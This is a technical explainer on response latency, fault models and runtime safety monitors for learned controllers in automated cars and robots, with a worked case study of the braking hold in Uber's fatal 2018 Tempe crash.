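# Safety Checking and Response Time in Learned Controllers

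## What a safety check costs in time

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs determine what a machine does. Examples include a neural network that steers a car directly from camera images and a trained perception model that finds pedestrians for a hand-written planner, since the planner can brake only for pedestrians the model detects. Failures of these models include overlooking an object and giving a correct answer too late, so engineers add a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the learned controller or the state of the machine and decides whether to intervene. When it does, the fallback takes over, which may be a simpler controller or a single manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. The switching rule defines when control passes to the fallback and when it passes back.

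All of this takes time, and the machine keeps moving meanwhile. Picture an automated car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a fallen crate in its lane. The sensors have to register the crate, the learned controller has to produce a command, the monitor has to check it, control may have to switch to the fallback, and the brakes have to build up force. Together these make up the response latency, the time from an event in the world to the machine's physical reaction. The longest response latency that still lets the machine avoid harm is its time budget. A safe design has to satisfy

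$$t_{sense}+t_{decide}+t_{check}+t_{switch}+t_{act}\le T_{budget}$$

For a car that can only brake in a straight line, the budget follows from school physics. At speed *v* and deceleration *a* the car needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. If it first senses the obstacle at distance *D*, whatever distance remains after braking is what it can afford to spend on thinking:

$$T_{budget}=\frac{D-v^2/2a}{v}$$

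With hard braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in 25 m. A crate 40 m away leaves 15 m to spare, or 0.75 s for the whole chain, while a crate 25 m away leaves no time.

*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, by Yu, Hu and colleagues, applies the same condition to the small pods and shuttles that the firm PerceptIn had put into commercial service. At a typical 5.6 m/s, braking at about 4 m/s², these vehicles take 4 m to brake to a stop. Sensing and computing add 164 ms on average before braking starts, the data bus about 1 ms, and the mechanical parts about 19 ms. With these delays, the vehicle can avoid anything it detects at 5 m or more. Nearly all the latency a designer can reduce is therefore in the computing, where any safety check also has to run.

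### The price of 0.2 seconds

Suppose the crate comes into view at exactly 25 m. A car that brakes at once stops just short of it. If a check delays the brake command by 0.2 s, the car covers 4 m at full speed and has 21 m left to brake. The square of its speed at the crate is 400 − 2 × 8 × 21 = 64, so it hits the crate at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h.

| Delay from the check | Distance covered before braking | Speed at an obstacle 25 m away | Distance needed to stop in time |
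|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 m | 4.0 m/s | 26 m |
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 5.7 m/s | 27 m |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 8.0 m/s | 29 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 12.6 m/s | 35 m |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 17.9 m/s | 45 m |

For an obstacle right at the braking distance, the impact speed is √(2*avt*), where *t* is the delay. Because impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, the first 50 ms add as much to it as the next 150 ms. Once the delay exceeds the time budget, the car can no longer avoid the crash, but braking can still make it much milder. At 8 m/s the car carries only 16% of the kinetic energy it had at 20 m/s.

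Delays of this size are ordinary. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 277 ms for a driverless racing stack at a 2025 student competition, compared with 600 to 700 ms for a typical human driver's reaction. At 20 m/s, a car travels 5.5 m before the software responds and 12 to 14 m before a person does. The comparison is rough because a driver who knows the road may begin to react well before the event.

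### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car makers already work with such a limit, which ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls the fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, define it as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the scheme to connected devices, splits the time a safety mechanism uses into a detection interval, from the fault to its discovery, and a reaction interval, from discovery to a controlled state. Together, these must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. If a vehicle switches to a backup channel, the switch must fit too, as *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving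 System* (2021) requires of the logic that chooses between channels.

The standard's time interval closely resembles the time budget, but the two start and end at different points. The standard's interval starts with a fault in the electronics, whereas the time budget starts with an event on the road. The standard's interval also runs until the hazardous event, so it includes braking. The time budget leaves braking out. At 20 m/s a crate 40 m away is 2 s from impact, but the formula subtracts the braking distance first, which leaves only 0.75 s for sensing, deciding, checking, switching and actuating. Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. A network that runs exactly as built, on sound hardware, and still overlooks a pedestrian fits that scope poorly.

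The interval is also hard to determine. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticizes the standard for asking engineers to identify and divide the interval while offering very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues note that engineers can log the moment of a fault precisely, but they judge the onset of the hazardous event, which ends the interval, subjectively. They propose computing a hazard score from 0 to 100 using quantities such as proximity, relative speed and visibility. The hazardous event begins when the score passes a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

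### The recoverable set and the monitor's two errors

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. For the braking car, these are the combinations of distance and speed *v* in which the distance is at least *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is the available deceleration. At 20 m/s, the minimum distance is 25 m on a dry road. If rain halves the available deceleration to 4 m/s², the minimum rises to 50 m, and a monitor that still assumes a dry road will intervene too late for the fallback to stop the car in time.

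The recoverable set depends on the machine's actual fallback. Earlier work on "time-to-react", the longest a car can keep to its planned path and still avoid a collision, assumed a fixed evasive move such as full braking or full steering. *Safety Metric Aware Trajectory Repairing for Automated Driving* (2024) argues that the car's controller will not follow that move exactly, and that the move may lead into other traffic or be physically impossible. The paper instead uses a feasible time-to-react, the longest the car can keep to its path before its own planner can no longer produce an escape trajectory that its controller can follow. When this time reaches zero, the car is at the edge of its recoverable set.

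A monitor has to trigger before the last point at which braking can still stop the car in time, because the car keeps moving while the monitor checks and switches. The trigger must come *v* × *t* metres earlier, where *t* is here the total time from the trigger until the brakes start to act. If *t* is 0.3 s without the extra check, the trigger must come at 31 m, which is 1.55 s before the car would arrive. Adding a 0.2 s check moves the trigger to 35 m, or 1.75 s before arrival.

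Because of those extra metres, the monitor must predict further ahead. If the crate is replaced by a person walking towards the kerb, who may speed up or slow down at 1 m/s², her position when the car arrives is uncertain by 1.2 m either way at the later trigger and by 1.5 m at the earlier one. A monitor that brakes whenever this range of positions reaches the lane will therefore brake for more people who were going to stop at the kerb. Each such case is a false alarm, meaning an intervention when the learned controller would have been safe. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) gives the same warning about automatic emergency brakes, which become hypersensitive if engineers set them to act too long before a collision.

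A designer who adds the check but leaves the trigger at 31 m gets the opposite error, a missed detection. The monitor fails to intervene, or intervenes too late, when the learned controller is about to cause harm. Late interventions count as missed because an alarm raised after the system has left the recoverable set cannot prevent the crash. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts any detection later than 0.5 s as a false negative. Its monitor detects high-priority events sooner because they sit higher in the hierarchy of checks, so adding a check can delay the ones below it.

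A slow check has to trigger earlier, which adds false alarms, so it is worth having only if its accuracy removes more false alarms than the earlier trigger adds. The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on how much harm each does. Engineers can account for both in a single measure called performability, which is the useful work a system delivers despite failures.

### Rare long delays

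So far the delay has been one fixed number, but real computing delays vary. The average is a poor guide to safety, because one late response at the wrong moment can cause a crash. The shuttles that Yu and colleagues describe can avoid objects 5 m away at their mean computing latency of 164 ms. At their worst-case latency of 740 ms, the object has to be at least 8.3 m away. If the designers set the braking trigger for the mean, the vehicle will occasionally brake too late, but setting it for the worst case will make it brake early nearly every time.

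Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, measured how much delay a car can tolerate in particular situations by holding back the control command for longer and longer until the car crashed. A car following another at 20 km/h, 10 m behind, could tolerate 621.8 ms when the leader braked suddenly. At 25 km/h, with something emerging from behind an obstruction 3.9 m ahead, the limit fell to 159.5 ms. The driving software they measured, chiefly Baidu's Apollo, took 73.73 ms on average and 203.16 ms at worst. Its average time is therefore within the 159.5 ms limit, but its worst time exceeds it, and adding a 100 ms check to every decision would push the average over the limit too.

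A redesign can recover some of this time. Liu and colleagues cut the worst case to 123.93 ms, inside the 159.5 ms limit, by giving dangerous objects a faster path through the software and scheduling the work better. In simulation, the new design avoided 93% of accidents. The time they saved could be used for a safety check or a wider margin, but not both.

The software is slowest in the scenes that leave it the least time to react. Liu and colleagues found that latency rises with traffic density, and *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that closer and denser obstacles make perception slower.

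The harm also rises sharply once the delay passes a certain point. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) describes an experiment that added artificial delay to networks that drive directly from sensor input. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the cars completed 91.65 to 100% of their routes. Completion began to fall at about 150 ms, and at 200 ms it was 0 to 8.35%. The delay at which this drop occurs will differ with speed, vehicle and controller. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that racing cars show the same pattern because they run close to the limits of their tyres, where one scheduling spike can destabilise the controller. Their framework paper gives only a schematic curve, so the measured drop is stronger evidence, but both support their advice to report the whole distribution of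 delays.

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025), an industry benchmark for the chips and software that run driving models, scores the 99.9th percentile, the delay that all but one response in a thousand stay within. Testing time partly limits the choice of percentile, because a higher one would need more samples and a valid run already takes about a day. At 15 camera frames a second, one frame in a thousand is about one every 67 seconds. A system with an excellent score can therefore still exceed its rated delay about once a minute, and the score does not show by how much.

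The alternative is to accept some late answers but limit how many come close together. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues note in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that tight upper bounds on computing time are hard to find on modern hardware, and that a missed deadline matters far more during a sharp manoeuvre than in steady driving. They use "weakly hard" constraints, under which at least *m* of any *k* consecutive computations must finish on time, or no more than a set number may be late in a row. The second form suits the braking car. If the controller updates ten times a second and repeats its last command whenever an update is late, three late updates in a row can delay its response by up to 0.3 s, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 6 m.

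### Before the action or beside it

Some checks run before the machine acts. The controller proposes a command, and the monitor releases or blocks it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes telecommunications controllers that can try an action on a digital twin, a virtual copy kept up to date with the real network, before they execute it. Asking a remote human operator is a slow check of the same type. *LAVQA* (2025) counts its delay as the operator's response time plus the transmission time in both directions.

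Other checks run beside the controller. The command goes straight to the machine, and the monitor overrides it if it detects a problem. In the shuttles of Yu and colleagues, radar and sonar signals bypass the main computer and can command the brakes directly. This path takes 30 ms, against 149 ms for the main pipeline at its fastest, and lets the vehicle stop for objects 4.1 m away, almost the physical limit. Yu and colleagues add that conventional modular redundancy, which duplicates components, doesn't help when the computing is too slow or the vision algorithms are wrong. The main pipeline controls their vehicles more than 90% of the time. That is enough for a shuttle capped at 20 mph, but passengers in a faster vehicle might not tolerate emergency braking during much of the remaining time.

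A check that runs beside the controller also has a time limit. If it runs periodically, a fault that arises just after one check finishes goes undetected for a full period plus the running time of the next check. If the period is 100 ms and the running time is 50 ms, the car can travel 3 m before the monitor detects the fault. Texas Instruments tells users of one of its microcontrollers to run such checks often enough for the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval.

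For the car and the crate, it is usually better to run the check during the action than before it. If the learned controller correctly commands braking, checking first adds 4 m to the stopping distance. If the controller wrongly drives on, holding back its command gains nothing, because the car keeps rolling during the check. Checking first is better when the command itself does irreversible harm, as when a robot arm drops a heavy part above a worker. A 0.2 s wait barely slows the arm's work, but an override 0.2 s after the release is useless.

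Faster checks can also be less accurate. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a safety layer, a simple obstacle detector, that runs beside a car's main software and has much lower latency. In a test with an obstacle in the next lane, brief false detections caused some extra braking, which the design's override rule kept small.

### Machines that cannot stop

Braking to a halt is an attractive fallback because once the car is standing still in a safe place, the monitor's checks have no time limit. But a car that loses its steering software in the fast lane may have to drive on for some time before it can stop safely. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* concludes that a system that must keep driving after a failure needs redundant hardware and software. ISO gives separate guidance for functions that must stay available for safety.

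An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-flight, so its fallback controller must be able to fly it for the rest of the flight and land it. The recoverable set contains the combinations of height, speed and attitude from which the fallback can do this. A slow check uses up height or airspeed instead of metres of road, and near the ground there may be very little of either. False alarms are also more serious, because unless the switching rule provides a way back, one mistaken intervention leaves the aircraft on its simpler controller until it lands.

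## How learned controllers fail

A safety check is worth the delay it adds only if it can catch failures that occur in practice. Engineers list the ways a component can fail in a fault model, with probabilities where known. A learned controller can fail because of faults in the electronics it runs on, but it can also produce a wrong output when every part works as designed.

### Six classes of fault

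The simplest failure is a wrong output on an ordinary input. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested it on 500 configurations of ten standard simulated tasks, and it completed 243. A model like this can keep issuing confident commands after the robot misses a grasp.

Learned controllers can fail on inputs unlike anything in their training data. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (Biondi, Nesti and colleagues) cites a Tesla accident as an example. Someone can also deliberately cause a failure, for instance by altering a stop sign so that the network doesn't recognise it.

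An output can also flicker between answers. In a sequence from *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), a pedestrian walks behind roadside vegetation and vanishes from one model's output in frames 7 and 9. *Albireo* (2026) explains that such gaps occur because the detector scores each frame separately, so blur or partial cover can push a visible object below the detection threshold for one frame. If the tracking software then deletes the object and requires several new detections to restore it, the object stays missing for several frames. In an example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a predicted road boundary flickers for a single frame, and the car begins a manoeuvre, then aborts it one frame later.

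A correct output can arrive late. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a traffic-sign reader on a small in-car computer. The reader takes about 20 ms to classify each candidate sign, so ten candidates take about 0.2 s.

Finally, hardware faults can corrupt a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the intermediate results of its computation). Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip single bits in either. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping two bits in a driving network's weights made a simulated car accelerate into the vehicle ahead.

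One type of fault can become another as it passes through the software. *FaultGene* (2026) deliberately delays sensor data in a test rig that runs driving software on real computing hardware. The rig treats any frame delayed beyond the perception model's tolerance as dropped, so a delay becomes missing data.

The table matches the six classes to five checks. An input-novelty detector estimates how far an input lies from the training data. A plausibility test compares the output with physical limits, earlier outputs or readings from other sensors.

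| Fault | Repeat the computation | Different model | Novelty detector | Deadline timer | Plausibility test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, ordinary input | No | If its errors differ | No | No | If the output is physically implausible |
| Wrong output, unfamiliar input | No | If its training differed enough | Yes, within its accuracy | No | If the output is physically implausible |
| Flickering output | No | If it detects the object in that frame | Rarely | No | Yes, by comparing frames |
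| Correct but late output | No, adds delay | Only if it is faster | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Corrupted weights or activations | Yes, but corrupted weights need a separate copy | Yes, on separate hardware | No | Only if the program stalls | If the error is large |
| Manipulated input | No | If the manipulation does not fool it too | Sometimes | No | If another source contradicts the output |
| **Time cost** | One more run, or little on parallel hardware | The slower model's run time | Small for a small detector | None if on time, otherwise the full deadline | Under 0.1 ms for simple rules, plus any frames it waits for |

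Simple rules are quick because they do not process images. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that checks a simulated car's current state takes 0.003 ms per step, and one that looks ahead takes 0.075 ms. A small extra network can also be fast. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a custom chip running an agent's controller and a small network that estimates how critical the current step is. The controller takes 0.94 ms per run, and the small network takes less than 0.01 ms. A novelty detector of that size would add about as little time, while running the controller twice in sequence would add another 0.94 ms.

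Waiting for more evidence usually adds more delay than computation does. Mishra and colleagues' sign reader takes a vote over its last five classifications of each sign. The vote takes 0.07 ms and raises accuracy by 10.58 percentage points, but the reader registers a genuine change of label only after several frames of contrary evidence. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor for a driving model that replans about every 100 ms. Combining five consecutive verdicts is meant to filter out inconsistencies that the next plan would correct anyway, but the five verdicts span 0.4 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 8 m.

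### Confidence as an alarm

The alarm that needs the least extra computation would be the model's own confidence, which it already computes. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers, such as the rotation of the wrist, and assigns a probability to every value each number could take. The probabilities of the seven chosen values can serve as a confidence score. But the model learned to imitate demonstrated movements, so a high score means that one movement clearly fits the current picture better than the alternatives, not that the task is likely to succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) therefore treats the score as a proxy for success that needs testing.

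Godwin tested how well OpenVLA's confidence separates failed attempts from successful ones. In a random pair of one failed and one successful attempt, a useful alarm should give the failed one the higher risk score nearly every time, while random guessing would do so half the time. OpenVLA's confidence did so in 44.85% of comparisons on 100 held-out attempts, 42 of which were failures. That sample is too small to distinguish the result from chance. On 50 separate validation attempts, the figure was about 56%, slightly above chance.

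Retraining the model on its own successes and failures raised the share of correct comparisons from 44.85% to 73%, so more than a quarter were still wrong. The retrained models completed 55% of the tasks on average, compared with 58% before. A linear readout of the original model's internal signals, with only 4,097 parameters, reached 64% without changing the controller. The data are insufficient to tell whether retraining is better than the readout, and Godwin tested neither as a trigger for intervention.

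A model is calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence succeed. Zollo and Zemel found that robot models are systematically overconfident in some dimensions of movement and underconfident in others, and they propose correcting each dimension separately. They also averaged the confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction, which consistently reduced the calibration error but required extra runs of the model. Their results come from simulation.

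A model's score can be well calibrated without indicating which attempts will fail. A model that output 58% before each of Godwin's 100 test attempts would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its score would not distinguish failures from successes.

### Identical copies and different models

Running copies of a network on separate computers can catch hardware faults, but not the network's own mistakes. If two computers process the same camera frame and a bit flips in one, their outputs may differ, and comparing them exposes the fault. With three computers, a vote can also show which one is wrong. But if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, every copy does the same arithmetic on the same numbers and makes the same mistake, so comparing the outputs doesn't reveal it.

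Repeating the computation on one computer protects against fewer faults than running it on separate computers. It exposes a passing error in the arithmetic, which is unlikely to recur in the same place, but misses a corrupted weight in memory, because the second run reads the same corrupted number. Separate computers avoid this problem, but Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* that two similar networks may not finish at the same time. Engineers have to synchronise them, and the comparison has to wait for the slower one.

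An N-version system uses different models instead, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures how much their mistakes differ using two quantities. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. Suppose two detectors are given a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting rule lies between the two values, since voting cannot recover an object that every detector missed.

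Certainty and coverage are equal when the models voting are working, identical copies. The copies all miss the same objects, so a vote among a hundred of them is exactly as reliable as a single copy. When the models are different, certainty and coverage differ, and a vote can improve reliability more when the models' errors overlap less.

Identical copies of a controller repeat an error reliably only when they receive identical inputs. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that 38% to 58% of paired simulated robot episodes ended differently on reruns with unchanged weights. In an audit of some of these reruns, even the first camera images differed, possibly because the simulator's graphics processing is not deterministic. Two copies with separate cameras could also disagree without a hardware fault, and a monitor that treats every disagreement as a fault would raise false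 alarms.

### What bit flips do to driving and robot models

Researchers inject hardware faults to find out how much they matter. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and let it drive in the CARLA simulator. The car started at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle, in four traffic situations. They tested five types of fault 20 times in each situation, for a total of 400 drives of up to a minute each.

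When the researchers flipped two randomly chosen bits at random times, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of drives. It left its lane in 1%, no more often than without faults, and never crashed. The researchers then searched for the most damaging pairs of bits and flipped them at the most dangerous moments. The car followed too closely in 42.25% of drives, left its lane in 76% and crashed in 85.5%. Most of the difference came from the choice of bits, since the car still left its lane in 68% of drives when the researchers used the same search but flipped the bits at random times.

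The random result may be too reassuring because those trials flipped only sign bits, while the search also chose exponent bits, which set a number's order of magnitude. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit but not two. However, the memory can repair both flips if they fall in different memory words.

These drives also show how much time a monitor has to act. When a fault steered the car to the right, the car left its lane 1.32 s after the flip on average, and accidents followed at 2.93 s. A rule check that takes a fraction of a millisecond fits easily into this time. So does a 0.4 s wait for repeated evidence, although it leaves the fallback less time to steer back.

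Models that control robot arms also tolerate random bit flips much better than chosen ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that OpenVLA completed 88% of simulated tasks with intact weights, 80% after 300 random flips, and none after a few deliberately chosen flips. On a real arm, another model succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with random flips and 14 of 20 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

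The effect of bit flips also depends on the number format. The models in these tests stored their weights as 8-bit integers, which limit how far one flip can move a value. In a 16-bit floating-point format, ten or more random flips made a related model output values that were not numbers. Such a failure stops the robot's task, but a simple range check catches it immediately.

A wrong output can also do more harm the longer it stays in force. Xie and colleagues injected random errors into the computations of an agent that plays Minecraft, with at least 100 trials per task. The agent's planner, a language model that sets subtasks, began to fail when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong. Its controller, which chooses each movement, withstood about 1 in 10,000. One reason is that a single plan governs hundreds of steps, while the controller chooses again at every step and can correct its last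 mistake. Results from a game agent are only indirect evidence about physical robots, but the same reasoning applies to a corrupted weight, which affects every frame until someone reloads the model.

Flips of this kind are rare. Saxena (2021), in a set of Nvidia slides titled *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, puts the raw rate of transient chip faults at tens of thousands per billion hours, or roughly one every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. In older neutron-beam tests, equivalent to 2,000 years of natural exposure, no undetected errors remained once error correction was on throughout the memory. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed 257 of its 500 tasks with no hardware fault. Driving models are far more reliable, but for any learned controller whose own errors outnumber its hardware faults, a second identical copy protects against the less common kind of failure.

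### Failures that come in clusters

Classical reliability engineering assumes that components fail at random, independently of one another and at a constant rate. If a component fails λ times per hour on average, its probability of failing within *t* hours is

$$P(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

Saxena gives the example of a component that fails 200 times per billion hours. The probability that it fails during a two-hour drive is 4 in 10 million. The probability that two independent components both fail is the square of that, about 1.6 in 10 trillion. Adding a second copy therefore appears to make the system 2.5 million times safer.

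Assuming independent failures is reasonable for a cosmic ray, which strikes one chip and not its neighbour, but not for errors in the model. If the network misreads a scene, the second copy is certain to fail too, so squaring the probability is wrong. Saxena likewise separates random hardware faults from systematic ones, such as design errors, and recommends redundant systems of different design for systematic faults.

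The failure rate is not constant either. Errors in Xie and colleagues' Minecraft agent do little harm while it looks for trees, but they can ruin the task once it starts chopping one down. A car's failure rate depends on the roads, the weather and the traffic.

Errors also cluster in time, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts two causes of misjudged positions. Errors can be independent of each other when raindrops or snowflakes disturb the measurements, but an error caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car recurs for as long as that car is in view.

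Clustering of missed detections can turn a negligible risk into a serious one. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the vehicle in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in 14 given consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion. If the overall miss rate stays at 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 1 in 40. At 30 frames a second, the 14 frames last less than half a second.

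An average detection rate doesn't show whether a detector's misses are scattered or consecutive. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A detector that misses every fourth frame can therefore be safer than one that misses far fewer frames, all in a row.

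## Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while one employee supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

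### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when its radar first detected the woman, 107 m ahead and 5.6 s before impact. The software then relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to classify her.

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
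| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | None |
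| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Judges a collision imminent; holds back braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ends the hold, sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car lost some speed after the 2.5 s mark only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

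The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its tracking history (its past positions). Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. It then assumed that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. Neither assumption fits a pedestrian crossing the road. Unstable labels are a common fault in perception models, but here each change also erased the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways.

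The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured velocity, and only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 28 m to stop. To stop in time, it had to start braking within roughly 4.0 s of the first radar detection, but the software took 4.4 s to judge a collision imminent. The car was therefore already unable to stop in time at that limit before the one-second hold began.

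### Action suppression

Uber called the hold "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (rate of change in deceleration) above 5 m/s³. The software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. If the hazard remained after the second and braking within the software's limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, but did not brake hard to soften the impact.

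Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes an earlier NTSB statement that Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control. The final report corrects this, stating that the software could brake hard, but only after the hold and only if doing so would prevent the crash.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the hold because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and acting on each of them immediately would have caused needless extreme manoeuvres.

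The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the hold began. If it had started braking then, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had. Ignoring brake lag, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* calculated a similar 24 mph, using the preliminary report's figure of 1.3 s of braking. Removing the hold would therefore have achieved little unless Uber also let the car brake more abruptly.

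### Volvo's brakes and the human operator

The XC90 came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber modified the car to switch this system off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

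Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking at 1.4 s. In 17 of the variations, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear before it reached her. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walk, which favours Volvo's system. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

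With Volvo's system off, the operator was the remaining safeguard. Uber expected her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. But the car did not alert her when the hold began. An alert then would have given her only 1.2 s to look up, recognise the danger and brake, probably too little to avoid the collision.

The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It also noted that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation fails less often.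 About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one.

### How much waiting reduces false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports a hazard in a fraction *p* of its cycles. To reduce false alarms, the designer lets the car brake only after *k* warnings in a row. If errors in different cycles are independent, the probability that *k* given cycles are all wrong is *p*ᵏ. If errors persist, so that one wrong warning follows another with probability *q*, it is

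$$P_{false}=p\,q^{\,k-1}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3, the probability of three false warnings in a row is one in a billion if they are independent. If the chance *q* that one false warning follows another is 0.9, the probability is 0.00081, only 19% below that of a single false warning. In both cases, a car that waits for *k* warnings brakes *k* − 1 cycles later than one that acts on the first.

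The table uses these values and counts an unbroken run of false warnings as one needless braking.

| Warnings required | Added delay | Distance at 20 m/s | Needless brakings, independent errors | Needless brakings, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 m | 36 per hour | 3.6 per hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2 m | 1 in 28 hours | 3.2 per hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 4 m | 1 in 28,000 hours | 2.9 per hour |
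| 6 | 0.5 s | 10 m | Practically none | 2.1 per hour |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 20 m | Practically none | 1.3 per hour |

Persistent errors are fewer to begin with because the same number of wrong cycles is grouped into fewer, longer runs. But waiting a full second removes only about two-thirds of them, while waiting two extra cycles makes independent errors negligible. A one-second hold is therefore hard to justify for either kind of error, since it is far longer than independent errors require and still leaves many of the persistent ones.

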